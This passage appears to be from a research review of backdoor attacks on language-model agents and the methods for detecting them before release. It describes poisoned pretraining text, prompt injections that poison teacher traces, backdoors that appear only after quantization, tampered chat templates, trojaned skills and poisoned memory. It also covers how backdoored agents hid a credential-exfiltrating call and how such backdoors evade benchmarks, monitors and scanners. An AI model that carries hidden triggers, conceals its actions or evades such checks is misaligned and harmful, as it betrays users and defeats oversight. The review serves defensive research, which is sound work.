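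Success rates measured during training fit their account. With declarations and the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% right after pretraining, before the model had learned to hold a conversation. It rose to 92.0% after training on the worked examples and then hardly changed. Clean training had taught the model how to act on what it had read. The model had also learned a general pattern, because file paths absent from the poisoned text worked as well as those in it.

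### What one success in 32 attempts means

Let $s_x$ be the probability that the agent produces the payload in one attempt at request $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}_x$ be the average over all test requests. The two measures are then

$$\text{single attempt}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[s_x\right],\qquad \text{32 attempts}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-s_x)^{32}\right]$$

If every request were equally vulnerable, a 1.8% success rate on a single attempt would rise to about 44% over 32 attempts. With the rare string, only 10.5% of requests produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of requests.

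Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a released agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker does not care who the victim is. The single-attempt rate better reflects the risk to a particular user who makes a particular request once, and with the file-path trigger that rate is still about one in two.

The controls support the claim that the poison caused the behaviour. Models trained on clean text never produced the payload. Poisoned models never produced it when answering 300 ordinary requests after post-training, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts at the rare-string tasks without the trigger.

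They report no matching control for file paths, which matters because the two triggers came with different kinds of request. The prompts in the file-path tests requested help setting up machines, and the published example mentions a remote setup script. The rare-string tests excluded requests to download or install anything. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. A poisoned model might also run the payload when a setup request contains a different company's path.

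### Model size and the number of poisoned documents

The success rate rose steeply with model size in both series that used declarations. All three models were trained on the same text, so the amount of poison cannot explain the rise. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models better retain rare associations through later training, and expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable.

That is a long extrapolation from three sizes, the largest of which is tiny by commercial standards. Results also varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated several published attacks under common conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One type of backdoor that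 had worked almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. They tested fine-tuning, so their results do not contradict the trend in pretraining, but they are a reason not to extend it by a factor of a hundred.

Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison, using declarations and the rare string on the 4-billion-parameter model. With 50,000 poisoned documents the payload appeared for 0.8% of requests, and with 2,500 (one part in 200,000 of the text) for 1.4%. The 1.4% means that 14 of 1,000 requests produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts, and the rate for a single attempt was 0.07%. Without the trigger the rate was zero, so a trace of the backdoor had probably survived, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

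Each of these settings had only one training run, and the results do not form a clear pattern. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens reached 20.8%, while the larger model trained on the same number among 100 billion tokens reached 0.8%. Dilution or chance could explain the difference. With 250 documents, none of the five tested combinations of model and trigger produced the payload.

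The figure of 250 comes from an earlier and more alarming result. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to plant a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every size, and those made up just 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

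Until then, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues argue that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text they train on. When they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Many backdoor studies give the amount of poisoned data as a percentage, which may therefore make an attack on a large data set look harder than it is.

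Their main payload was much simpler, though. The trigger made the model write gibberish, and they judged success by how unpredictable the text became. They measured this during and directly after pretraining, so the backdoor didn't have to survive post-training. Gibberish needs no precision, whereas an agent has to reproduce a working command, with the right address, in a conversation format it learned later. These differences probably explain why 250 documents succeeded in one study and failed in the other. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

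For the fraudulent personal assistant, the evidence from pretraining is weaker than the evidence from fine-tuning. The assistant's payload varies, because it has to look up the emergency contacts and write to each of them. Its trigger, a trip abroad, can be worded in many ways. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that adaptive payloads would last as well as fixed strings. Their agents were also weak. The 4-billion-parameter model matched the reference command exactly in 11.5% of clean tests, compared with 11.9% for an unpoisoned model. The backdoor did no visible harm to the model's ordinary work, but that work was much simpler than an assistant's.

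### Poisoned places where agents collect training data

Developers need thousands of traces to fine-tune an agent, and having people produce them is expensive. Many instead have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks on websites and with tools, then train a cheaper "student" agent on its traces. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that attackers can exploit this process to poison the traces without editing them directly.

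The attacker puts two things on a web page that the teacher is likely to visit: a trigger, and a prompt injection that tells the teacher to take a malicious action. If the teacher obeys, its trace records the action next to the trigger, and the student learns to connect them. With $o$ for the normal content of the page, $t$ for the trigger, $j$ for the injected instruction and $a^\dagger$ for the malicious action, the two stages are

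$$\text{teacher: }(o,t,j)\rightarrow a^\dagger,\qquad \text{student: }(o,t)\rightarrow a^\dagger$$

Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this one affects the weights of another model, which then needs no instruction. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning.

Boisvert and colleagues tested environment poisoning in a simulated customer-service job, where they poisoned 200 of about 4,000 traces (5%), and on a set of realistic websites, where they poisoned 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%). The student models trained on these traces were open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The payload was a tool call that sent confidential information about the user to the attacker's server, and an attack counted as a success only when the call used the attacker's address. They report that a small number of poisoned demonstrations made agents leak the information with over 80% success. That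 figure covers several routes, including direct poisoning of fine-tuning data, so it is not the rate for environment poisoning alone.

An outsider would find some of these conditions hard to meet. The attacker has to guess which pages the teacher will visit, know which actions the developer's software accepts, and control enough pages to reach a few percent of the traces. The teacher also has to follow the injected instruction. The attack as defined leaves that instruction in the recorded observations, where a developer could search for it. An attacker would find the conditions easier to meet if the target were a personal assistant whose developer collected traces from live mailboxes, because anyone can send an email.

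### Backdoors that appear only after compression

Phones and home computers often lack the memory for a full-size model, so people store each weight with fewer bits. This compression, called quantization, works like rounding. In a format that kept one decimal place, 0.31 and 0.34 would both become 0.3, so whoever publishes the model could pick either value without changing the compressed version. Liu and Yan (2026) used this freedom in *AGENTQ* to build agents that behave well as published but act maliciously once the user compresses them.

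They first planted an ordinary backdoor, which gave a set of weights $\theta_h$. They then trained the model to behave normally again, but allowed each weight to move only within the range that rounds to the same compressed value:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_m(\theta)=Q_m(\theta_h)\ \text{ for every format } m$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from normal behaviour, and $Q_m$ is compression into format $m$. The training removes the backdoor from the full-precision model, while the constraint guarantees that the compressed model is identical to the backdoored one. Liu and Yan imposed the constraint for three common formats at once because the attacker cannot know which format a user will choose.

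Other researchers had already planted backdoors this way in models that only write text. When Liu and Yan applied the same method to an agent, the backdoor survived but the agent became useless. After compression, it made about five tool calls where one was needed. They solved the problem by changing only about the first two-thirds of the model's layers, because the later layers help produce well-formed tool calls.

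They tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and three payloads: calling a particular tool, slipping an identifier into a tool's input, and recommending a particular company. At full precision, no trigger set off any payload. After compression, the attack success rate was between 76% and 100%, and above 90% in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and payload. Each rate is for whichever of the three formats suited the attack best, so the rate might be lower in another format. Clean performance mostly stayed close to that of the original models, but in the worst cases it fell to 71% of the original score.

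Two further tests, on compressed 9-billion-parameter models, more closely resemble the fraudulent assistant. In one, the trigger was in the result of a tool call rather than in the user's request. The payload appeared in all 30 runs of the compressed model and in none of the 30 runs at full precision. In the other, a banking agent copied an account value it had read during the task into an outgoing transaction in 20 of 20 runs for each value tested.

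The attack depends on how the format rounds. It reached 87% with one other popular method, which rounds each weight separately, and 0% with another, which rounds each weight in a way that depends on its neighbours. Liu and Yan did not test models above 9 billion parameters. Even so, the result shows a gap in ordinary practice, because a reviewer who examines only the full-precision files can approve a model that users will compress before running. Those users may assume that the review still applies.

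### Altered chat templates

Along with the weights, many published model files include a chat template, a short program that formats each conversation as the model expects. It runs every time someone sends the model a message. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in this program without changing the weights.

In their scenario, the attacker downloads a legitimate model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and publishes the file again. If $\mathcal{T}$ is the original template, the altered one is

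$$\mathcal{T}'(m)=\begin{cases}\text{prepend}\left(\pi,\ \mathcal{T}(m)\right) & \text{if } \tau \text{ occurs in } m_u\\ \mathcal{T}(m) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is the conversation, $m_u$ is the user's latest message, $\tau$ is a trigger phrase and $\pi$ is a hidden instruction. The template puts $\pi$ before everything else, including the developer's instructions, in the position that models treat as most authoritative.

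Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. When the hidden instruction was to give wrong answers, the trigger cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15%. When it was to include a link to the attacker's website, the models did so in more than 80% of cases. Responses to requests without the trigger did not measurably change. The researchers also ran 3,868 episodes on two standard tests for agents. The altered templates took control of the agents' tools and got past every defence against prompt injection that those tests provide. Such defences look for malicious text in what users and tools send to the model, but this instruction comes from the template.

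The hidden instruction affects the model much like an injected one, although it is part of the released product. The attack requires no training, so it costs little and a model's size does not protect it. Fogel and colleagues suggest that better models may be more exposed, since the attack relies on their ability to follow instructions. An assistant with such a template would respond to a phrase in its owner's request. It would respond to a trip in the calendar only if the template also checked the results of tool calls, which would be a small change to the program but is not part of the published design.

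An altered template is readable text, so a person who opens the file and knows what to look for can find the extra lines, but few people look. The automated security scans of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, did not flag the altered files. In April 2026 the site held over 1.8 million files of the relevant type but only 3,130 distinct templates. With so few templates, the site could plausibly compare each one with the version the model's original developer published.

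### Models hidden in add-ons

Users can extend many agents with skills, which are installable packages of code and settings for a particular job, such as summarising notes. Some skills contain their own small model. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts the backdoor in that model, so the agent's main model stays clean.

The hidden model scores how well the settings of each request match the trigger. If the score passes a threshold, the skill runs the payload, and otherwise it does its advertised job. The trigger is a combination of ordinary settings. Combinations of two or three worked best, because a single setting occurred too often in innocent requests and the model learned combinations of four or more less reliably. The training data included near misses in which all but one setting matched.

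Tie and colleagues built 13 skills, eight of them with a trigger. They tested hidden models with 0.5 to 7.1 billion parameters on 396 triggered requests and 571 others. The payload ran in 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered cases on average, depending on the model. In a separate test, poisoning 3% of the training data was enough to reach a rate of 91.7%.

They describe the effect on normal use as small, with accuracy on untriggered requests falling by at most 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy here means the share of untriggered requests for which the skill did not run the payload, so a drop of 4.2 points means that the payload misfired on about one request in 24. Some of the untriggered requests were deliberate near misses, so everyday use would probably cause fewer misfires. Even so, a payload that sent pleas for money at anything like that rate would be discovered quickly.

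This design helps the attacker because the condition is stored in the hidden model's weights, so nobody can read it in the skill's code. The payload, however, is a separate branch of the skill's program in this design. A reviewer who read the code could see that a summarising tool was also able to send messages, but not when it would send them. Tie and colleagues worked in a simulated environment, used a harmless payload that wrote a marker file, and tested no defences.

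### Planning, memory and tools compared

These experiments used different agents and tasks, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven published attacks in a single framework and grouped them by whether they interfere with the agent's planning, memory or tools. The tasks were answering questions, writing code, shopping on the web and making driving decisions. An attack counted as successful when a triggered agent did what the attacker wanted, such as deleting a database or stopping a car suddenly.

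| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.6% | 78.0% | 60.3% |
| Claude | 10.4% | 54.8% | 23.1% |
| Gemini | 39.5% | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen | 35.4% | 55.5% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek | 27.8% | 38.9% | 42.2% |

Attacks on memory had the highest average in four of the five families. Feng and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since an agent that retrieves a poisoned text puts it back into its own input, where it can influence every later step. Elsewhere they present the GPT figures as the "persistence" of triggers, but these are average attack success rates and do not measure whether triggers survive later training.

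The ranking is less solid than it appears in the table. In the GPT row, the planning average comes from a single attack, because the other planning attack requires access to the weights. The tools average combines one attack that succeeded about 88% of the time with another that succeeded about 33% of the time. The gap between those two is wider than the gap between memory and planning, so the choice of attack mattered at least as much as the stage. The averages also leave out the shopping task, where the order was reversed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which followed the planning attack in 97.4% of cases and none of the memory or tool attacks.

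Most of these attacks do not change the model's weights, so they apply to a released assistant only if the supplier ships it with the poisoned memory or tool, such as a document store of travel advice.

### What each attack requires and who could notice it

Li and colleagues classify attackers who target fine-tuning by what they control: the training data, the weights, an adapter (a small downloadable set of extra weights), or only the examples they upload to a fine-tuning service. The list doesn't include web text, chat templates or skills, so a developer who guarded only the fine-tuning stage would still be exposed to backdoors planted through them.

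A digital signature can prove that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, but the publisher may have planted the backdoor before signing. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that signatures, file fingerprints and published lists of components make a product's history clearer but do not establish that it behaves safely.

| Point of entry | Access needed | What the attacker alters | Who could notice |
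|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Publishing documents that the developer will collect | Web text, and through it the weights | The developer, by screening the text, though declarations look ordinary |
| Places where agents collect traces | Control of a page or tool that the teacher agent uses | The teacher's traces, and through them the student's weights | The developer, by searching the traces for injected instructions and unexplained actions |
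| Weights that users will compress | Control of the training and of the published weights | Full-precision weights, within the limits of rounding | Anyone who tests the compressed version and happens on the trigger |
| Chat template | Republishing a model file | A few lines of the template | Anyone who compares the template with the original |
| Model inside a skill | Publishing an add-on | The skill's own model and the code it controls | A reviewer who reads the code, who could find the payload but not its trigger |
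| Memory or document store | Writing to the store before release | Stored text | The supplier, by checking what is in the store and who put it there |

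## Experiments on finding a backdoor before release

The simplest way to check an agent is to give it ordinary tasks and watch what it does. A rare trigger may never come up, though. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor fires every time. By the formula for ordinary tests in the first section, the probability that 10,000 of them expose the backdoor is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}\approx 9.5\%$$

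Suppose one request in 100,000 contains the trigger. A tester needs about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, by the rule of thumb $3/p$, where $p$ is the share of requests that contain the trigger. If the released agent handles 10 million requests a day, the backdoor will fire about 100 times a day. These figures are invented, but a popular agent will soon handle far more requests than its testers could run.

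If the trigger is a rare string, even 300,000 tests will probably find nothing. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{22}$ five-token sequences, and testers who write normal requests will almost certainly never type the one the attacker chose, so $p$ is effectively zero.

Backdoors are a little easier to find when an inexact version of the trigger can set them off. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. A model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while a third model was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports experiments in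 which substitute words, not used to plant the backdoors, set them off. However, an attacker can make the trigger more exact by training the model on near misses.

Malware scans do not detect a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor is learned behaviour and contains no malicious code. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends these scans for malicious code hidden in a model's files.

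### SilentCall and the benchmarks that miss it

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the date-triggered agent mentioned in the first section and tried four ways of detecting it. They began with about 9,500 generated conversations in which an assistant does software work by running commands, and made two copies of each. The clean copy has a system date before 2026, while the poisoned copy has a date in 2026 and one extra command that uploads the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

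An attack counted as successful if the agent issued the malicious call, which happened in at least 99.6% of 1,000 triggered conversations and at most 0.6% of untriggered ones. In 95% to 97% of successful attacks, the agent also issued the correct call. At the models' most predictable setting, no reply mentioned the upload. An unaltered model with the same upload in its history mentioned it in over 90% of replies, so the backdoored agents had learned not to mention it. Nothing in the training rewarded this omission, but the poisoned training examples kept the replies from the clean examples they were copied from, which had no upload to mention.

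Pallakonda and colleagues also trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. Training never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, however large their share of the data, but regularly did with about 1,000 or more.

The backdoor stayed hidden better when the training data contained at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on no more than 2% of untriggered requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker therefore cannot just keep adding poisoned examples, because an agent that misfires often is easy to catch. However, a developer who unknowingly trains on such data cannot spot the backdoor from the training loss. Four runs with the same data ended with almost identical losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

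Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor, because they average over ordinary behaviour and the agent ordinarily behaved normally. On 18 of them, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored within a point of the original on average. The smaller backdoored models lost about six points, but a clean model fine-tuned in the same way lost seven. Pallakonda and colleagues also looked for damage on four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and caution. The backdoored models did better than the clean one on one of these and about as well on another. The largest gap, almost eight points on a test of social bias, appeared in only one model size and could have been chance, since there was only one clean model for comparison.

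The other three methods detected the backdoor. One is a monitor that checks each tool call before the software executes it. A small classifier flagged all 3,181 malicious calls in the test, but it also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. When a language model with 2 billion parameters reviewed the most serious flags in context, false alarms fell to 1.73% and the monitor still caught every malicious call.

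Every malicious call was the same command, so the monitor's perfect score shows only that it recognises that command in many contexts. A smaller reviewing model let two of the calls through because the user had been asking about credentials for the same storage service, so the upload looked like part of the task. A monitor can catch a backdoor before release only if some test triggers the backdoor.

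### Sampling at high temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of the next token. If the model gives token $i$ the score $z_i$, it chooses that token with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Raising $T$ makes unlikely choices more common. If an agent is 10,000 times as likely to stop as to begin a malicious call at $T=1$, it is only 100 times as likely at $T=2$. A tester can use this to draw out a planted action without knowing the trigger.

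Pallakonda and colleagues gave their agents 1,000 requests without the trigger at each of several temperatures and repeated the test ten times. At a temperature of 2, the backdoored models issued the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests. The clean models never issued it in 12,000 attempts at the two highest temperatures. At a rate of 2.1%, a tester needs about 145 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the call at least once. That is far fewer than 300,000, and the method needs only the published weights.

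But the experimenters knew what to look for and searched the output for the planted command. A real tester would have to recognise an unknown payload among ordinary mistakes. These mistakes also become more common at high temperature, where one backdoored model's rate of correct tool calls fell from about 90% to 69%. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that their classifier could pick out the suspicious calls, but have not tested this on other payloads. Their test requests also came from the same collection as the training conversations and lacked only the date, so the backdoor may have been unusually easy to trigger.

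An attacker can reduce misfires with a second stage of training that rewards the model for issuing the malicious call only when the trigger is present. In one case this cut misfires at $T=1.2$ from 1.28% to 0.66%. The models trained this way were still detectable at $T=2$, but nobody had trained them specifically to pass a high-temperature test.

### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

Fine-tuning on poisoned data changes a model's weights, but so does fine-tuning on clean data. A weight audit therefore asks whether a suspect model has moved further from its base, the model it was built from, than clean training would explain. Pallakonda and colleagues measured the movement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares two collections of numbers:

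$$D=\max_w\left|F_{\text{suspect}}(w)-F_{\text{base}}(w)\right|$$

$F(w)$ is the share of weights no larger than $w$, so $D$ is the largest gap between the two shares at any value of $w$. They calculated $D$ for each block of weights and took the largest result for each model.

| Model size | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
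| 8 billion | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

No fixed cut-off would work for both sizes, because the larger clean model moved further than the smaller poisoned one. An auditor has to train a clean model for comparison and divide the suspect model's movement by the clean model's. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious. But the poisoned models had trained for about twice as many steps as the clean ones, and at equal steps the larger model's ratio fell to 1.25. A second comparison, of the models' internal activations, still separated the larger pair but barely separated the smaller one.

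Pallakonda and colleagues trained only one clean model of each size, so the experiment cannot show how much $D$ varies between honest training runs. The comparison models were also trained on the suspect models' data, with the poisoned half removed. An outside auditor would not have that data, and a dishonest publisher could misdescribe how it trained the model. The researchers say they have not tested how well the audit works when the auditor's training differs from the publisher's.

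### Anomaly scores on internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has read and what it is about to write. A trigger may push the activations into an unusual pattern. An anomaly detector records the activations on clean examples and then measures how far a new case lies from them. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, is

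$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations under test, $\mu$ is the average over the clean examples, and $\Sigma$ describes how the clean activations vary. A deviation counts for more in directions where clean activations hardly vary.

Yang and colleagues tested a detector of this kind, called DAN, on their shopping agents. DAN was designed in 2022 for models that sort texts into categories. They tried it on agents with the trigger in the request and agents with the trigger in an observation, each trained on 50 poisoned traces. In one version of the test the defender did not know at which step the trigger appeared. In the other the defender knew and checked only the next thought. They reported two measures:

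- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 100% and a coin toss 50%.
- **False acceptance rate** is the share of triggered cases that pass as clean. It depends on the threshold, which Yang and colleagues set so that 5% of clean validation cases would raise a false alarm.

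| Trigger location | Step known to defender | AUROC | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | 74% | 95–96% |
| Request | Yes | 81–82% | 83–91% |
| Observation | No | 62–65% | 100% |
| Observation | Yes | 68–69% | 100% |

The ranges cover two ways of summarising the activations. The AUROC of 82% averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would raise far too many false alarms. At the chosen threshold, DAN missed most triggered cases. A detector that flagged 5% of cases at random would have a false acceptance rate of 95%, so DAN was useful only when the trigger was in the request and the defender knew the step.

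Yang and colleagues blame the length of an agent's output. The planted behaviour may be a short phrase in a long thought, and its effect on the activations is easily lost among normal variation. False alarms also accumulate over the steps of a run. If a detector raises a false alarm on 5% of clean steps and the steps are independent, it will flag about 40% of clean ten-step runs. To reduce that to 5% of runs, the defender must limit false alarms to about 0.5% of steps, and a threshold that strict will miss even more triggered cases.

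### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one particular pattern in the activations. A researcher collects activations from two contrasting sets of texts, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v=\bar{h}_A-\bar{h}_B,\qquad \text{score}(h)=v\cdot h$$

The difference $v$ points from one kind of text towards the other, and the score measures how far a new set of activations lies in that direction.

Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, tested such probes in 2024 on "sleeper agents", language models the company had trained to misbehave in response to a trigger. One type repeated a hostile sentence, and the other wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. Some probes did so even though the contrasting texts contained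 no information about the trigger.

Later work supports the idea that triggers leave detectable traces in a model's activations. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found that some features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the behaviour, so finding such a feature may not be enough to disable the backdoor.

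Both experiments used models that produced text or code and contained backdoors the researchers already understood. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal might not carry over to another model family, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor. This applies only partly to a general probe, which can be built without knowing the trigger. The probe still cannot respond until the trigger appears, so its chance of finding a backdoor before release depends, as in ordinary testing, on whether a test happens to include the trigger. It would make a triggered test easier to recognise, which matters most when the payload is subtle.

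### Searching for the planted output

Trigger reconstruction searches for an input that sets off the backdoor, so that a defender doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, a defender can take each category in turn and look for a short phrase that pushes every review into it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that even this simple search has to exclude innocent words such as "magnificent", which naturally make a review positive.

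With a generative model, the defender does not know the planted output either. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues calculate that a planted sentence of seven tokens could be any of $32{,}000^7$ sequences, or about $3\times10^{31}$. They used four existing search methods to look for the trigger and output at the same time, but the searches oscillated between poor solutions and never converged.

Their own method, BAIT, looks only for the output. During poisoning, a model learns to produce the same sentence after many different requests, so each word of that sentence becomes a strong cue for the next. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may complete the sentence without the trigger. BAIT takes about 20 clean prompts, adds a candidate first token $a_1$ to each, and calculates the average probability of every possible next token:

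$$\bar{P}(a_t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P_\theta\left(a_t\mid x_i,\ a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\right)$$

$x_i$ is one of the $n$ prompts, and the formula does not include the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the first token of a planted sentence leads to the same continuation after every prompt, whereas the continuation of an ordinary first token varies with the prompt. BAIT repeats the test for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds a sequence with a consistently high probability. The tester needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

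On 153 models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods that Shen and colleagues adapted to language models. BAIT also came first, with a perfect AUROC of 1.00, in the language-model round (round 19) of a public contest run by TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. The contest result is useful support because the entrants did not choose the models.

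*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes further tests of BAIT on harder cases. Some backdoors activated only when two separate phrases appeared together. Others were in three closed OpenAI models that the testers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. The tests on these models show that an outsider can scan a model without its weights. The backdoors still produced fixed passages of text, such as propaganda.

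In tests, BAIT has failed on backdoors that did not fit its assumptions. The backdoor in *bi-GRPO* (2025) makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The model's output varies with the request, and BAIT classified the one model tested as clean. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was input length, and BAIT either found nothing or returned unrelated text.

BAIT looks well suited to detecting a fixed malicious command like SilentCall's, but none of these tests used tool calls. Tool calls could also cause false alarms, because even a clean agent writes them in a rigid format and may complete one similarly whatever the prompt.

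### Extracting the trigger from the model's memory

Language models can repeat parts of their training data word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use this to obtain possible triggers from the model itself. Their scanner needs the weights but no clean copy of the model and no further training. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, trigger included.
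2. It groups the results and picks out pieces of text that recur.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores how much the model behaves as if it had read a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if at least one changes the output enough.

The score in step 3 is a loss, with lower values for more likely triggers:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

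Here $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The first term measures attention, which is how a model draws on earlier text as it processes later text. The backdoored models drew very little on the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, as if they handled the trigger separately. The second term measures the model's uncertainty about what to write, which falls when a trigger commits the model to one response. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present.

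The main test used 41 models that produce a fixed sentence when triggered, including two that other people had published. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of them. In most of the five failures, the scanner either did not extract the trigger from the recovered text or did not rank it among the ten best candidates. The scanner also succeeded on five of six models that write insecure code when triggered. In one of those five, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

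None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On a site with over a million model files, even a 1% rate would mean examining more than 10,000 clean models by hand.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of their fixed-sentence models. On two families of 12 models each, they report detection rates of 92% and 77% for BAIT, against 100% and 83% for their own scanner. The BAIT rates do not both correspond to whole numbers out of 12, so the comparison is only approximate.

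The paper describes the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first three steps, but step 4 used a different test for each payload. For the fixed sentence, it compared the similarity of the outputs, and for insecure code, it used a program that looks for known security flaws. Scanning an agent would require a test for unexpected tool calls. That seems feasible, but the experiments covered only text and code.

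### Triggers that are meanings

Microsoft's scanner looks mainly for fixed strings. A calendar can show a trip abroad as a flight number, a hotel booking or the name of a city, so the fraudulent assistant's poisoned examples might share no distinctive phrase.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes an experiment on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of one of the books, which would not have triggered the backdoor but might have given an investigator a clue. The experiment used a single sampling setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses hundreds, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for such triggers but does not show how the whole scanner would perform.

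Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind when the defender already knows the payload. They searched for a change to the model's activations that makes the model carry out the planted action without the trigger, then compared that change with interpretable features, hoping to find one such as "the year is 2028". The method recovered triggers from simple backdoors built for the purpose but failed in more realistic settings.

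This approach suits the assistant better than a search for strings, because a defender worried about false pleas for money already knows roughly what the payload is. Even if the approach worked reliably, an assistant without a backdoor might produce some of the same evidence. If it read that its owner had lost a wallet abroad, it could reasonably offer to write to the family, just as the word "magnificent" naturally makes a review positive.

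### Detectors for the fraudulent assistant

| Method | What it needs | Tested on tool calls | Main difficulty with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-temperature sampling | Weights and a way to recognise the payload | Yes, with one fixed command | A plea to a relative looks much like a normal message |
| Weight audit | Weights, the base model and a clean model trained in the same way | Yes, with the same agent | The supplier may not disclose how it trained the model |
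| DAN | Activations and clean examples | Yes, on shopping agents | It missed every trigger in an observation, which is where the trip appears |
| Linear probes | Activations while the agent runs | No, only on text and code | A trip has to be in the calendar before the probe can respond |
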